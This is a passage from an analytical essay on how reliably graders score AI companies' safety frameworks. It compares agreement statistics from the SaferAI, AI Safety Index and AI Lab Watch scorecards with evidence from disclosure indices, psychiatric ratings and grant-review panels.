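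Drawing five companies with replacement gives only 3,125 ordered draws, so the interval for the example can be calculated without simulation, and it runs from 0.05 to 0.78. The low values come from draws such as Alder four times and Birch once, where the companies hardly differ and alpha is therefore low. An estimate of 0.70 from five companies is thus compatible with almost no reliability and with reliability just below Krippendorff's upper threshold.

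Nine or twelve companies are better, but not by much. For an ICC of 0.70 with three graders, the standard formula, which assumes roughly bell-shaped variation, gives these 95% intervals:

| Number of companies | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0.36 to 0.91 |
| 12 | 0.41 to 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.57 to 0.80 |

Estimates of agreement are quite uncertain even with 50 items. In the study by Zapf and colleagues, one ordered measure had an alpha of 0.70, with a bootstrap interval from 0.53 to 0.82. In their simulations, which tested nothing below 50 items, the intervals became more trustworthy as the number of items grew towards 200. With nine companies, even the bootstrap interval is only a rough guide to the uncertainty.

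The accuracy of the intervals also depends on how the scores are redrawn. Hayes and Krippendorff's software redraws pairs of scores instead of whole items and keeps the chance disagreement fixed. When Zapf and colleagues tried Krippendorff's version of this procedure on simulated sets of 100 items, the 95% intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time. They recommend redrawing whole items, as described above, and provide a free R script for it.

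SaferAI's 780 scores would help in estimating how well graders agree on a typical criterion. But the 65 scores for each company are not independent, because a vaguely worded framework makes many criteria hard to grade. An analyst who wants to generalise to other companies therefore has to resample whole companies, and there are only twelve.

All these intervals cover how the results might vary with different companies. Scorecard readers usually want to know how a different panel would have rated the same companies. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, points out that the usual estimates of uncertainty leave out the choice of graders. A simple check is to drop one grader at a time and recalculate alpha. In the example, alpha rises from 0.70 to 0.88 without the third grader and falls to 0.57 without either of the others.

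## How well graders have agreed in practice

Nobody appears to have published a kappa, an alpha or an ICC for people grading AI companies' safety frameworks, but researchers have measured agreement on similar tasks, from checking what AI companies disclose to reviewing grant applications. Graders agreed fairly well when finding a specific statement in a document, but mostly agreed much less when judging whether something was good enough.

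### Checking what companies disclose

The closest large test of grader agreement is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project of researchers at Stanford and other universities. They score AI companies on 100 yes/no indicators of what each one makes public about its main model, such as the sources of its training data and the energy used in training. Two team members separately score every company on every indicator, then settle their differences by discussion.

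The figures for the second edition come from Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and those for the third from Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*:

| Edition | Companies | Disagreements | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 148 of 1,000 | 85.2% | 0.67 |
| 2024 | 14 | 206 of 1,400 | 85.3% | about 0.70 (estimate) |
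| 2025 | 13 | 138 of 1,300 | 89.4% | about 0.78 (estimate) |

The team's accounts of the scoring give kappa only for the first edition. The two estimates assume that both graders awarded points about as often as the companies' average scores suggest, which puts chance agreement a little above 50%. The same method gives 0.68 for 2023, close to the kappa the team calculated.

Agreement hardly changed in 2024, even though the researchers had changed how they gathered evidence. In 2023 they had searched the internet for each company's disclosures. In 2024 they asked companies to submit a report that addressed every indicator, which Bommasani and colleagues expected to make the scoring less subjective. Agreement improved in 2025, after the team had rewritten most of the indicators and left only nine unchanged. Previously, a company earned a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description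 of multiple capabilities". Now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. The more precise wording probably helped, but the companies also changed. Their average score fell from 58 to 41, and it is easier for graders to agree about a company that has disclosed nothing.

Answering these yes/no questions is much easier than grading a safety framework. One indicator asks whether a company discloses its risk thresholds, and another whether it discloses a policy to protect whistleblowers. If two graders disagree, one can usually point to a passage the other missed. In 2023, most disagreements were about missed passages or fine details of how to interpret an indicator. Someone grading a framework has to judge whether the thresholds are low enough and whether the whistleblower policy would protect anyone, which no passage in the document can settle. Graders using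 a scale from A+ to F also have twelve boundaries to disagree about, instead of the single boundary in a yes/no question.

At the 2025 rate, two graders differ on about 11 of a company's 100 indicators. If each is stricter about half the time, most of these differences cancel out and their totals are about three points apart. If the same grader is always stricter, the gap is 11 points. Neither gap would move IBM from first place, with 95 points, or move xAI and Midjourney far from last place, with 14. But seven companies scored between 26 and 46, and an 11-point gap could reorder much of that group.

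The companies' replies changed the scores by about as much. After the two graders settled their differences, the team sent each company its scores and invited a response. In 2025, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators each, and their scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19. In 2023, when companies could only cite information that was already public, the eight that contested their scores gained an average of 1.25 points. Most of the 2025 gains probably came from new or clearer information, not from correcting the graders' mistakes.

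Six companies submitted no report in 2025, so the team looked for their disclosures itself. An AI search tool found relevant material that the researchers had missed for an average of 13 indicators per company. Raw agreement between graders does not reveal such gaps, because both graders work from the same file.

The graders also belonged to the team that ran the Index. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that future editions might use independent scorers to make the results easier to reproduce. Such scorers would know the indicators only from their written definitions, so they would probably agree somewhat less often.

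### Checking whether companies kept their promises

Graders in a similar project worked with vaguer text. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the American government. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes/no indicators. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%.

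Wang and colleagues describe the two graders' 75.6% raw agreement as "substantial agreement", a label Landis and Koch use for kappas above 0.60. With two possible scores and that level of raw agreement, the graders would have matched at least 47% of the time by chance, so the kappa can't have been higher than 0.54. The companies earned 53% of the points on average, which suggests a kappa of about 0.51.

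Two of the researchers had also worked on the Transparency Index, and the method was much the same. An important difference is that the Index team writes its own indicators and can make them easy to check, whereas Wang and colleagues took theirs word for word from the companies' commitments. The companies had promised, for example, to empower "trust and safety teams" and to protect children, without specifying what either would involve. Wang and colleagues name this ambiguity as a core source of disagreement, along with the uneven detail of companies' documents.

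The researchers developed more specific criteria as disagreements came up. To get credit for one promise, a company had to identify a trust and safety team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers had decided to give credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. This rule makes scores more consistent, but graders have to disregard the encryption even if they think it matters more than Meta's work with those organisations.

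Because the criteria changed during the scoring, the 75.6% doesn't measure how often two new graders would agree using the finished version. They might agree more often, since many of the hard questions now have an answer. But the researchers wrote those answers with these 16 companies in mind, so the criteria might not fit others as well.

Safety frameworks contain many sentences like the White House commitments. Alaga and colleagues warn that two people can read an imprecise commitment and disagree about what the company has promised. They want graders to penalise companies for vague commitments. That would give companies a reason to write more clearly, but graders would still have to agree on which commitments are too vague and how many marks to take off.

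### Two small tests with ordered scales

Graders of incidents and policies have also used ordered scales, which are closer to letter grades. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read reports of ten AI incidents. They rated each incident's severity for ten types of harm and assigned it one of the EU AI Act's risk levels. Both had the same instructions and were told to use only the reports.

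Before the reviewers discussed their ratings of the incident reports, their weighted kappa was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for risk level. Both figures use squared weights, which penalize small disagreements only lightly, so 0.31 is low. MIT attributes the disagreement to the reviewers' different levels of experience, gaps in the reports, and categories that call for judgment. All three could also affect a panel grading safety frameworks, which often omit the information graders most want.

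*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models while they are in use, reports a more encouraging result. Two people rated seven governance mechanisms on a four-point scale. They gave the same rating to five and were one point apart on the other two. Kappa was 0.74 with squared weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.53 unweighted. If the two had agreed on one more mechanism, kappa with squared weights would have been 0.87.

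The researchers chose squared weights for the kappa before comparing any ratings, so they could not pick whichever version looked best. They still treat the kappa only as supporting evidence and consider the raw counts clearer for so few items. A scorecard with nine companies has nearly the same problem, since one grader changing a single letter can move the kappa from one of Landis and Koch's labels to the next.

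### Three psychiatrists with one rubric

A much larger study, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), tested whether training and a detailed rubric are enough to make experts agree. The researchers wrote messages like those people with mental health problems might send to a chatbot, and collected 360 responses from four AI models. Three certified psychiatrists rated every response on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and the severity of potential harm, using five-point scales that described every level. They first spent 90 minutes going through the scales and discussing practice ratings, then worked alone, without knowing which model had written which response.

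The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the factor. Averaging the ratings of all three psychiatrists raised the range to between 0.223 and 0.556. Krippendorff's alpha was no higher than 0.21 on any factor and was negative on four. For comparison, Jafari and colleagues cite trials of the current American diagnostic manual, in which psychiatrists' agreement about patients also varied, with kappas from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

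The psychiatrists disagreed a good deal about everything, and slightly more about the topics where a bad response could do the most harm. Their ratings were on average 0.60 points away from the group's mean for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for responses about attention deficit disorder. The gap between the suicide and attention deficit responses is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

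Jafari and colleagues argue that most of this was principled disagreement rather than error. Their best evidence comes from the factor with the lowest ICC, which covers whether a response is clear about the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Another, Expert A, spread the ratings over 3, 4 and 5. Expert A gave 170 responses a 4, and Expert C gave 163 of those a 2.

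In interviews afterward, the experts explained their differing ratings. Expert C gave a high rating only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert C thought this reminder essential because a chatbot cannot know how isolated a user is or whom they could turn to. Expert A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. More generally, Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, Expert B asked whether a response would lead the person to seek help, and Expert C stressed the user's culture and circumstances.

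Expert A also tended to give higher ratings than Expert C. Across all factors, A's rating was higher in 52% of their comparisons and lower in only 15%, whereas random errors would have been more evenly split. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would have helped, because one expert would have had to give up a defensible view of good care.

If Jafari and colleagues are right, an average rating can mislead. If Expert A gives a response a 4 and Expert C gives it a 2, the average of 3 suggests a middling response, although one expert thought it was good and the other thought it was poor. Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice because it creates a compromise standard that nobody chose. They recommend that experts state their approach before they start rating, and that researchers keep the ratings linked to those approaches instead of merging them into one score.

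The argument is convincing for the factor about limits, though a better rubric would have helped even there. It could have included a separate item for whether the response contains an explicit reminder, which all three psychiatrists could have checked. They would then have disagreed only about whether a good response needs one. The evidence is weaker for the other factors. Only one psychiatrist represented each approach, so the effect of the approach can't be separated from that person's general strictness. No psychiatrist rated the same response twice, so the study also can't show how consistent each one was.

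Some of the low ICCs may also be due more to the responses than to the psychiatrists. Expert C's average ratings on the two factors about harm were 4.73 and 4.78 out of 5, so Expert C must have given nearly all the responses the same or similar scores. When ratings vary that little, even small disagreements lower the ICC. Jafari and colleagues also describe 5 as the best score in one passage and as the most harmful in another. They cite Expert C's high harm ratings as evidence of a coherent outlook, which holds only if 5 means most harmful.

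Adding more psychiatrists would make the average steadier, but it would still combine people who want different things from a chatbot, and it would depend on how many people with each view were on the panel. Graders of safety frameworks could easily divide in the same way. The Future of Life Institute reports in the Summer 2026 edition of its Index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a red line. Graders complained of a "moving goalpost", yet the grades for Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks rose in the same edition. One grader might reasonably think that a framework without a firm pause deserves a D at best, while another treats the pause as one commitment among many and gives credit for new detail elsewhere.

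### Reviewing grants and research papers

Scientists who review grant applications also score long documents about what somebody plans to do, and their field has far more experience with this. Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*, recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. In their study, 43 reviewers rated 25 applications, and agreement was close to zero. The reviewers disagreed about the applications' strengths and weaknesses, and about how to turn a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. Graders for the AI Safety Index have the second problem too, because they choose their own weights.

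The near-zero figure does not mean that the reviewers were guessing. The applications were all strong, which leaves little real variation to detect. Suppose a reviewer's score typically misses an application's true merit by one point, and that the true merit of all applications has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The ICC is the variance in merit divided by the total variance:

1.5² / (1.5² + 1²) = 0.69

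Now give the same reviewers only the best applications, whose merit has a standard deviation of 0.3 points:

0.3² / (0.3² + 1²) = 0.08

The reviewers are as accurate as before, but nearly all the variation in their scores now comes from their own errors. They could probably still tell a strong application from a hopeless one.

The low figure still matters, even with this explanation. Funders often have to choose between strong applications, and near-zero agreement makes that choice depend mainly on who the reviewers are.

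Reviewers of conference papers see a wider mix, because almost anyone can submit one. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) gives Krippendorff's alpha for the scores at a machine learning conference over four years:

| Year | Alpha |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.56 |
| 2018 | 0.42 |
| 2019 | 0.47 |
| 2020 | 0.39 |

All four are well above the result for grants but below Krippendorff's lower cut-off of 0.667. The drop from 0.56 to 0.39 suggests that a reliability figure from one edition of a scorecard may not hold for the next, when both the graders and the documents may have changed.

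### What to expect of framework grades

A panel that only recorded whether each framework contains certain commitments could expect raw agreement of roughly 75% to 90% and a kappa between about 0.5 and 0.8, the range covered by the White House study and the Transparency Index. Agreement on frameworks is more likely to fall in the lower half of that range, because companies write them in their own words and often leave themselves room for discretion. SaferAI's researchers have a harder task because they choose among seven levels for each criterion instead of two, though their checklists make it more like looking for specific statements.

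For letter grades, a reasonable guess is an ICC of 0.3 to 0.6 for a single grader, counting only the companies that have a framework. The two results from MIT and all four years of conference reviews fall in this range. Agreement was lower among the psychiatrists and higher between the two people who rated governance mechanisms, though those two rated only seven items.

The true figure could lie outside the range. Alaga and colleagues mention a survey that found strong agreement among experts on which safety and governance measures AI companies should take. Graders who share these ideals may give similar grades, but experts who all want independent audits can still disagree about how much credit a company deserves for promising to consider one. The AI Safety Index also does not specify the weights and describes only five of its thirteen grades, which probably reduces agreement.

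The five companies with a framework received grades from D to B- in the Summer 2026 Index, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 points on the usual American scale. If the ICC for a single grader is 0.6, two graders of the same framework would differ by about 0.6 points on average, roughly the gap between a C and a B-. If the ICC is 0.3, they would differ by about 1.1 points, slightly more than a full letter. Most companies with adjacent grades are only 0.3 or 0.4 points apart, so individual graders would often disagree about whether OpenAI's framework is better than Google DeepMind's, but few would rank xAI's above Anthropic's.

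## Why scorecards rank the same companies differently

The Future of Life Institute keeps its graders' individual grades confidential, but anyone can treat each published scorecard as a single grader and check how far they agree. Five companies appear on all three. The table shows SaferAI's totals from Stelling and colleagues, the grades for safety frameworks in the Summer 2026 Index, and the overall scores on AI Lab Watch (2025) as of 13 July 2025:

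| Company | SaferAI | AI Safety Index | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | 27% |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | C- | 5% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | D | 3% |

Anthropic is first and xAI last in every column. Google DeepMind's rank varies the most, from second on AI Lab Watch to third in the Index and fourth in SaferAI's ranking, where it is a point behind Meta.

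### Google DeepMind and Meta

Stelling and colleagues explain the discrepancy by noting that they score only what a framework explicitly commits the company to, while the other scorecards also cover things like safety research and the reports companies publish with new models. In their reading, Meta's framework has firmer commitments on modelling risks and more detail on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They conclude that the scorecards measure different things and don't contradict each other.

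For AI Lab Watch, the explanation holds up well. The site has seven weighted categories, and multiplying each weight by the difference in scores shows where Google DeepMind's lead of about 16 points comes from:

| Category | Weight | Google DeepMind | Meta | Points of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 1% | 7.6 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 28% | 3.9 |
| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% | 1.6 |
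| Preventing scheming | 21% | 8% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 13% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 4% | 0% | 0.5 |

Risk assessment here mostly means testing models for dangerous capabilities, not promising to test them. Risk assessment and research together account for about 70% of Google DeepMind's lead over Meta. Google DeepMind also scores higher in all seven categories, so no choice of weights could put Meta ahead.

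The site's smaller gaps are less reliable. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) admits not feeling "great about the numbers" and sees the site mostly as a collection of information. A reader asked in the comments what a score of 37%, 50% or 100% would mean, a fair question because the site describes both the scores and the weights as largely judgement calls. Google DeepMind's four-point lead over OpenAI could easily depend on those calls, but its lead over Meta probably doesn't.

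The explanation works for only one edition of the Index. Stelling and colleagues describe an Index with 33 indicators, which is the Summer 2025 edition. In that edition, Google DeepMind got a C- overall and Meta got a D, but both got a D+ for their frameworks. Google DeepMind's lead therefore came from other domains, as SaferAI's researchers say.

That changed in the Winter 2025 edition, which gave Google DeepMind's framework a C+ and Meta's a D+, a full letter apart. The gap shrank to one step the following summer. The Index covers safety research and model testing in separate domains, so neither should affect the framework grade. Either the graders counted them anyway, or they judged the frameworks differently from SaferAI.

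### A rank correlation of 0.9

A common way to compare two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the formula is

rank correlation = 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of companies and D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. SaferAI's order and the Summer 2026 Index's order for frameworks differ only in that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. Each moves by one rank, so D is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

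A correlation of 0.9 is easy to get with only five companies. Of the 120 ways to order them, five have a correlation of at least 0.9 with SaferAI's order: the order itself and the four that swap two neighbours. An unrelated scorecard would therefore reach 0.9 by chance one time in 24. If we assume that any competent grader would put Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two places, only 12 orders remain, and four of them reach 0.9.

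The correlation also depends on small differences in scores. If SaferAI had given Google DeepMind two more points, the correlation would be 1, whereas giving those two points to OpenAI instead would make it 0.8.

Using a different edition of the Index makes a bigger difference. In the Winter 2025 edition, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for their frameworks, while Meta and xAI got a D+. If companies with the same grade share the average of their ranks, the correlation with SaferAI's order drops to 0.58. Letter grades don't show small differences between companies, so some of this drop may be due to rounding. But the winter edition is in one respect the fairer comparison, because version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which SaferAI scored, was still in force when the winter panel met.

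By summer 2026, the two scorecards mostly covered different documents, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had issued new versions of their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute also gave its graders evidence on Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which SaferAI's researchers had left out because they considered the main policy more comprehensive. Of the ten possible pairs among the five companies, only OpenAI and xAI were compared on the same two documents in both scorecards.

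Agreement can be misleading when a company changes its policy from one scorecard to the next. Anthropic came first on both scorecards, even though it weakened its pledge to pause between the two. At least one of the Index's graders thought this change had damaged safety frameworks across the industry. Anthropic has since revised its policy again, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, the month the Index came out.

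### Shared indicators and evidence

The two scorecards would be hard to compare even if they covered identical documents, because the Index has used SaferAI's work in every edition since summer 2025. In the summer 2025 edition, graders saw SaferAI's actual scores. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) and *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), two of the four parts of the grading sheet, list SaferAI's criteria with a weight and a percentage for each company. Meta scored higher than Google DeepMind on identifying risks (33% to 17%) and on analysing them (36% to 31%). The two companies were almost level on governance.

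The graders had to convert these percentages into grades that measured something else. SaferAI's scores measure whether commitments are present, while the Summer 2025 grades expressed confidence that a framework would prevent catastrophic risks. A C meant "a moderate degree of confidence" and a D meant a low degree. Even a grader who accepted all of SaferAI's scores would have had no obvious way to decide whether 20% of an ideal framework deserved moderate or low confidence.

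In the two later editions, the institute left all the scoring to its own panel but kept SaferAI's indicators, and in Summer 2026 it used some of SaferAI's evidence too. Sharing indicators and evidence is better than showing graders another group's scores, but both groups still look for the same things.

If two scorecards rely on the same material, they can share errors, which raises the correlation between their scores without making either more accurate. Suppose companies' true quality has a variance of 1, and each scorecard adds errors with a variance of 1. If the errors are independent, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If half of the error variance comes from shared material, the correlation rises to (1 + 0.5)/(1 + 1) = 0.75, although each scorecard's error variance is still 1.

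AI Lab Watch did not base its scores on SaferAI's criteria, so it is a more independent check. Its ranking has a rank correlation of 0.7 with SaferAI's and 0.9 with the Summer 2026 framework grades. But it covers much more than frameworks, so even perfect agreement would be only weak evidence that people read the frameworks the same way.

### Scope, measurement and weights

Investors have long had a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six agencies gave to 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54.

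They then worked out where the disagreement came from. They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices and lobbying, and estimated how each agency combined its category scores into a rating. This let them split the disagreement into three parts:

| Source | What differs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | How agencies score the same category, for example judging labour practices by staff turnover or by court cases | 56% |
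| Scope | Which categories they include | 38% |
| Weights | How much each category counts | 6% |

Nobody can calculate such shares for the AI scorecards, because the scorecards have only five companies in common and the category scores from the Index's panel are unpublished. The three-way split can still help explain particular disagreements.

The disagreement between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch over Meta is mostly one of scope. The Index is harder to classify. SaferAI's scores for the four dimensions help, because they show which orders different weights could produce:

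| Dimension | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 32% | 23% | 22% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% | 27% | 21% |
| Risk treatment | 38% | 20% | 27% |
| Risk governance | 35% | 15% | 12% |

Different weights alone could explain why the Summer 2026 panel put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. Google DeepMind leads Meta only on risk treatment, but by seven points. It would be slightly ahead overall if risk treatment counted for a third of the total instead of a quarter and the other dimensions shared the rest equally. The Index's graders choose their own weights and could easily have used similar ones.

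Different weights can't explain why Google DeepMind and OpenAI both got a C+ in the winter grades. SaferAI scored OpenAI 7 to 23 points higher on each of its four dimensions, so OpenAI stays well ahead whatever the weights. The panel must have judged Google DeepMind's framework more favourably relative to OpenAI's than SaferAI did, or taken other things into account. In Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon's terms, the first would be a difference in measurement and the second a difference in scope.

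SaferAI's own scores have also shifted. OpenAI has not updated its framework since April 2025, but between the Summer 2025 Index and Stelling and colleagues' paper, its score rose from 27% to 32% on identification, and fell from 34% to 28% on analysis and from 38% to 35% on governance. SaferAI had dropped one of its 66 criteria in the meantime, and the earlier scores may have covered an older version of the framework. If they didn't, SaferAI's scores for the same document changed by three to six points per dimension. These changes partly cancel out in the total, but they are large compared with the one-point gap between Meta and Google DeepMind.

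Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found what they call a rater effect. An agency that scored a company higher than other agencies did in one category tended to do so in others, even unrelated ones. The agency's general opinion of the company seemed to affect scores that were supposed to be separate.

The AI scorecards could easily have the same problem. A grader who admires Google DeepMind's research might read a vague clause in its framework generously, which would fit the winter grades. Anthropic led five of the Index's six domains in Summer 2026, and readers can't tell how much of that lead comes from consistent quality and how much from graders' good general impression of the company.

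SaferAI's scores allow a rough test of whether a researcher's general opinion of a company affects its ratings, because one researcher initially scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. If the effect were large, the first three dimensions should correlate more closely with each other than with governance. Across the twelve companies, the correlations among the first three are 0.91, 0.56 and 0.55, and their correlations with governance are 0.47, 0.37 and 0.75. The first set is higher on average, but risk treatment, one of the three, correlates more closely with governance (0.75) than with either of the other two. This is weak evidence of a rater effect, though two other researchers reviewed all the scores, which could have hidden one.

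### SaferAI's work for G42

A grader can also have a stake in the result. SaferAI helped write the safety framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and scored it at 24%, behind only Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither the Index nor AI Lab Watch covers G42, so there is no outside grade to compare with SaferAI's.

The researchers may have been generous to a text that their own organisation had worked on. If they scored about eight of the 65 criteria just one step too high, giving 50% where 25% was right, that would account for G42's three-point lead over Meta.

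Even fair scoring could have given G42 an advantage. An adviser who knows what SaferAI looks for can suggest commitments that meet its criteria. The framework then contains more of those commitments, and its higher score is correct under the rubric. But the score partly reflects the help G42 received, which other companies didn't have when they wrote their frameworks.

G42's scores fit this second possibility. On identification, analysis and treatment, it scored only one to three points above the median company. On governance it scored 38%, against a median of 20%, and only Anthropic did better. With a median governance score, its total would have been about 20%, level with Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from established industries. If so, governance commitments would be some of the easiest for an adviser to add. G42 may also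 have cared about governance without prompting. To check for favouritism, outsiders could start by rescoring G42 on the governance criteria, ideally with the company's name removed.

The Future of Life Institute has a different kind of stake in its Index. The indicators now include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it has endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Both indicators belong to the information-sharing domain, so they can affect a company's overall grade but not the grade for its framework.

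## What happens to grades when graders discuss them

Graders who disagree often discuss their grades, as the Transparency Index's graders do, and the grades usually move closer together. Discussion may well improve the grades, but agreement after discussion is not evidence of reliability, because the grades are no longer independent.

If two people read a framework separately and both give it a C, each grade is some evidence of what a third person would give. If one of them gives a C and talks the other out of a B, the second C adds very little evidence. A panel whose chair dictated every grade would have a Krippendorff's alpha of 1, which means perfect agreement. Measuring a panel's reliability therefore requires saving the grades its members gave before they talked.

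Suppose a grader gives a company a D for governance and raises it to a B during the discussion. A colleague may have pointed out a clause on outside audits that the grader had missed, in which case the change corrects an error. The grader may have seen the clause but heard a good argument for giving it more weight. Or the grader may have deferred to a more eminent colleague as the meeting ran late.

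Correcting an error should bring different panels' grades closer together, because any panel that finds the overlooked clause will move its grade in the same direction. A good argument does this only if other panels also hear and accept it. Deference moves the grade towards the views of particular panel members, and another panel will have different members. Readers can't tell from the final grades which of the three occurred.

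### Two panels that each agree

In this invented example, two panels of three people grade the same three frameworks, first alone and then after a discussion:

| Framework | Panel 1, alone | Panel 1, after | Panel 2, alone | Panel 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fern | B, C, D | B, B, B | D, C, B | D, D, D |
| Gorse | D, C, B | D, D, D | B, C, D | B, B, B |
| Heath | D, C, F | D, D, D | D, C, F | D, D, D |

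With the usual points (3 for a B, down to 0 for an F), the graders in each panel at first disagree exactly as much as chance would predict, so alpha is 0 for both panels. But both panels' grades average to a C for Fern, a C for Gorse and a D for Heath.

In the discussion, everyone adopts the grades of their panel's first member. Alpha within each panel rises to 1, so someone who saw only one panel would see three experts in complete agreement. But Panel 1 now grades Fern two letters above Gorse, while Panel 2 does the opposite, and alpha between the two panels' grades falls from 1 to −0.25.

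The example is extreme, since graders who disagree this much would rarely produce identical averages. But averaging lets the graders' separate errors partly cancel out, and a panel loses that benefit if everyone adopts one member's grades.

### Grant panels that scored the same applications

Testing whether real panels behave like this requires giving the same documents to more than one panel. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) did so in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’* by recreating four National Institutes of Health review meetings. They recruited 42 experienced reviewers and collected 25 applications for cancer research, 16 of which had won funding at the first attempt.

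In each panel, three reviewers read an application closely and gave it a preliminary score from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed the better-scoring half of its applications for about 15 minutes each. Afterwards the three reviewers announced their final scores, and the other members recorded theirs privately. Krippendorff's alpha changed as follows:

| Scores | Within panels (average) | Between panels |
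|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Three reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Within a typical panel, members' final scores agreed almost closely enough to meet Krippendorff's lower cut-off for reliability, but those scores did not help predict what another panel would give the same application.

One application, which the researchers call Molloy, had a preliminary average of 3.0 in two of the panels. In one panel, the average stayed at 3.0. In the other, all three reviewers announced a 4 after the discussion. The chair then remarked that the panel had raised serious concerns and that "four is a very high score", and all three changed to a 5. The chair's remark, which the other panel did not hear, was about what a 4 means and did not point out anything new in the application.

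Pier and colleagues counted 71 exchanges, totaling 31 minutes across the four meetings, in which reviewers justified their own scores or challenged someone else's. Panels with more challenges also had more changed scores, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation between reviewers justifying their own scores and changed scores was only 0.11. Both figures come from eight data points, so they are only weak evidence that being challenged leads reviewers to change their scores.

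For the applications that panels discussed, alpha between panels was already −0.01 before the meetings and hardly changed afterward. Pier and colleagues' conclusion that different panels agree less after discussion is therefore probably too strong. They compare a preliminary alpha of 0.23 for all 25 applications with final alphas for only the discussed ones.

They also report that, for the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores grew from 0.71 points before discussion to 1.31 after. But a panel discussed an application only if its preliminary score was good, and the preliminary averages in this comparison all lay between 2.0 and 3.3. Those averages could not have been far apart, while the final scores were not limited to that range, so some widening was likely whatever happened in the meetings. The safer conclusion is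 that discussion greatly increased agreement within panels and did not increase it between them.

Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) had found much the same in Finland. They randomly divided 30 reviewers into two panels, and both panels reviewed the same 65 proposals for medical research. The weighted kappa between the panels' scores was 0.23, both after discussion and when the researchers instead averaged the reviewers' separate scores. The 95% intervals were wide (0.08 to 0.39 with discussion and 0.00 to 0.46 without), so discussion may have slightly raised or lowered agreement between the panels, but the results show no sign of the large gain in agreement that members would have noticed within their own panel.

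The pattern also appears outside grant review. Thirteen physicians judged the quality of care in the hospital records of 95 patients, then discussed their ratings in pairs and rated the records again. Reliability within pairs rose from 0.35 to 0.58, but across pairs it rose only from 0.14 to 0.17. Members of a pair agreed more than physicians from different pairs even before they discussed a record, apparently because they had learned each other's standards from earlier ones. Similarly, colleagues who have graded scorecards together for months at a single organisation may agree well even when they grade separately, but an outsider might still disagree with them.

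However, panels can agree with each other. Australia's medical research funder sent 60 applications from early-career researchers to two panels each, without telling the panels which applications were duplicated. The two panels made the same funding decision on 83% of them, compared with about 57% expected by chance. The experiment did not measure how much of this agreement was due to discussion.

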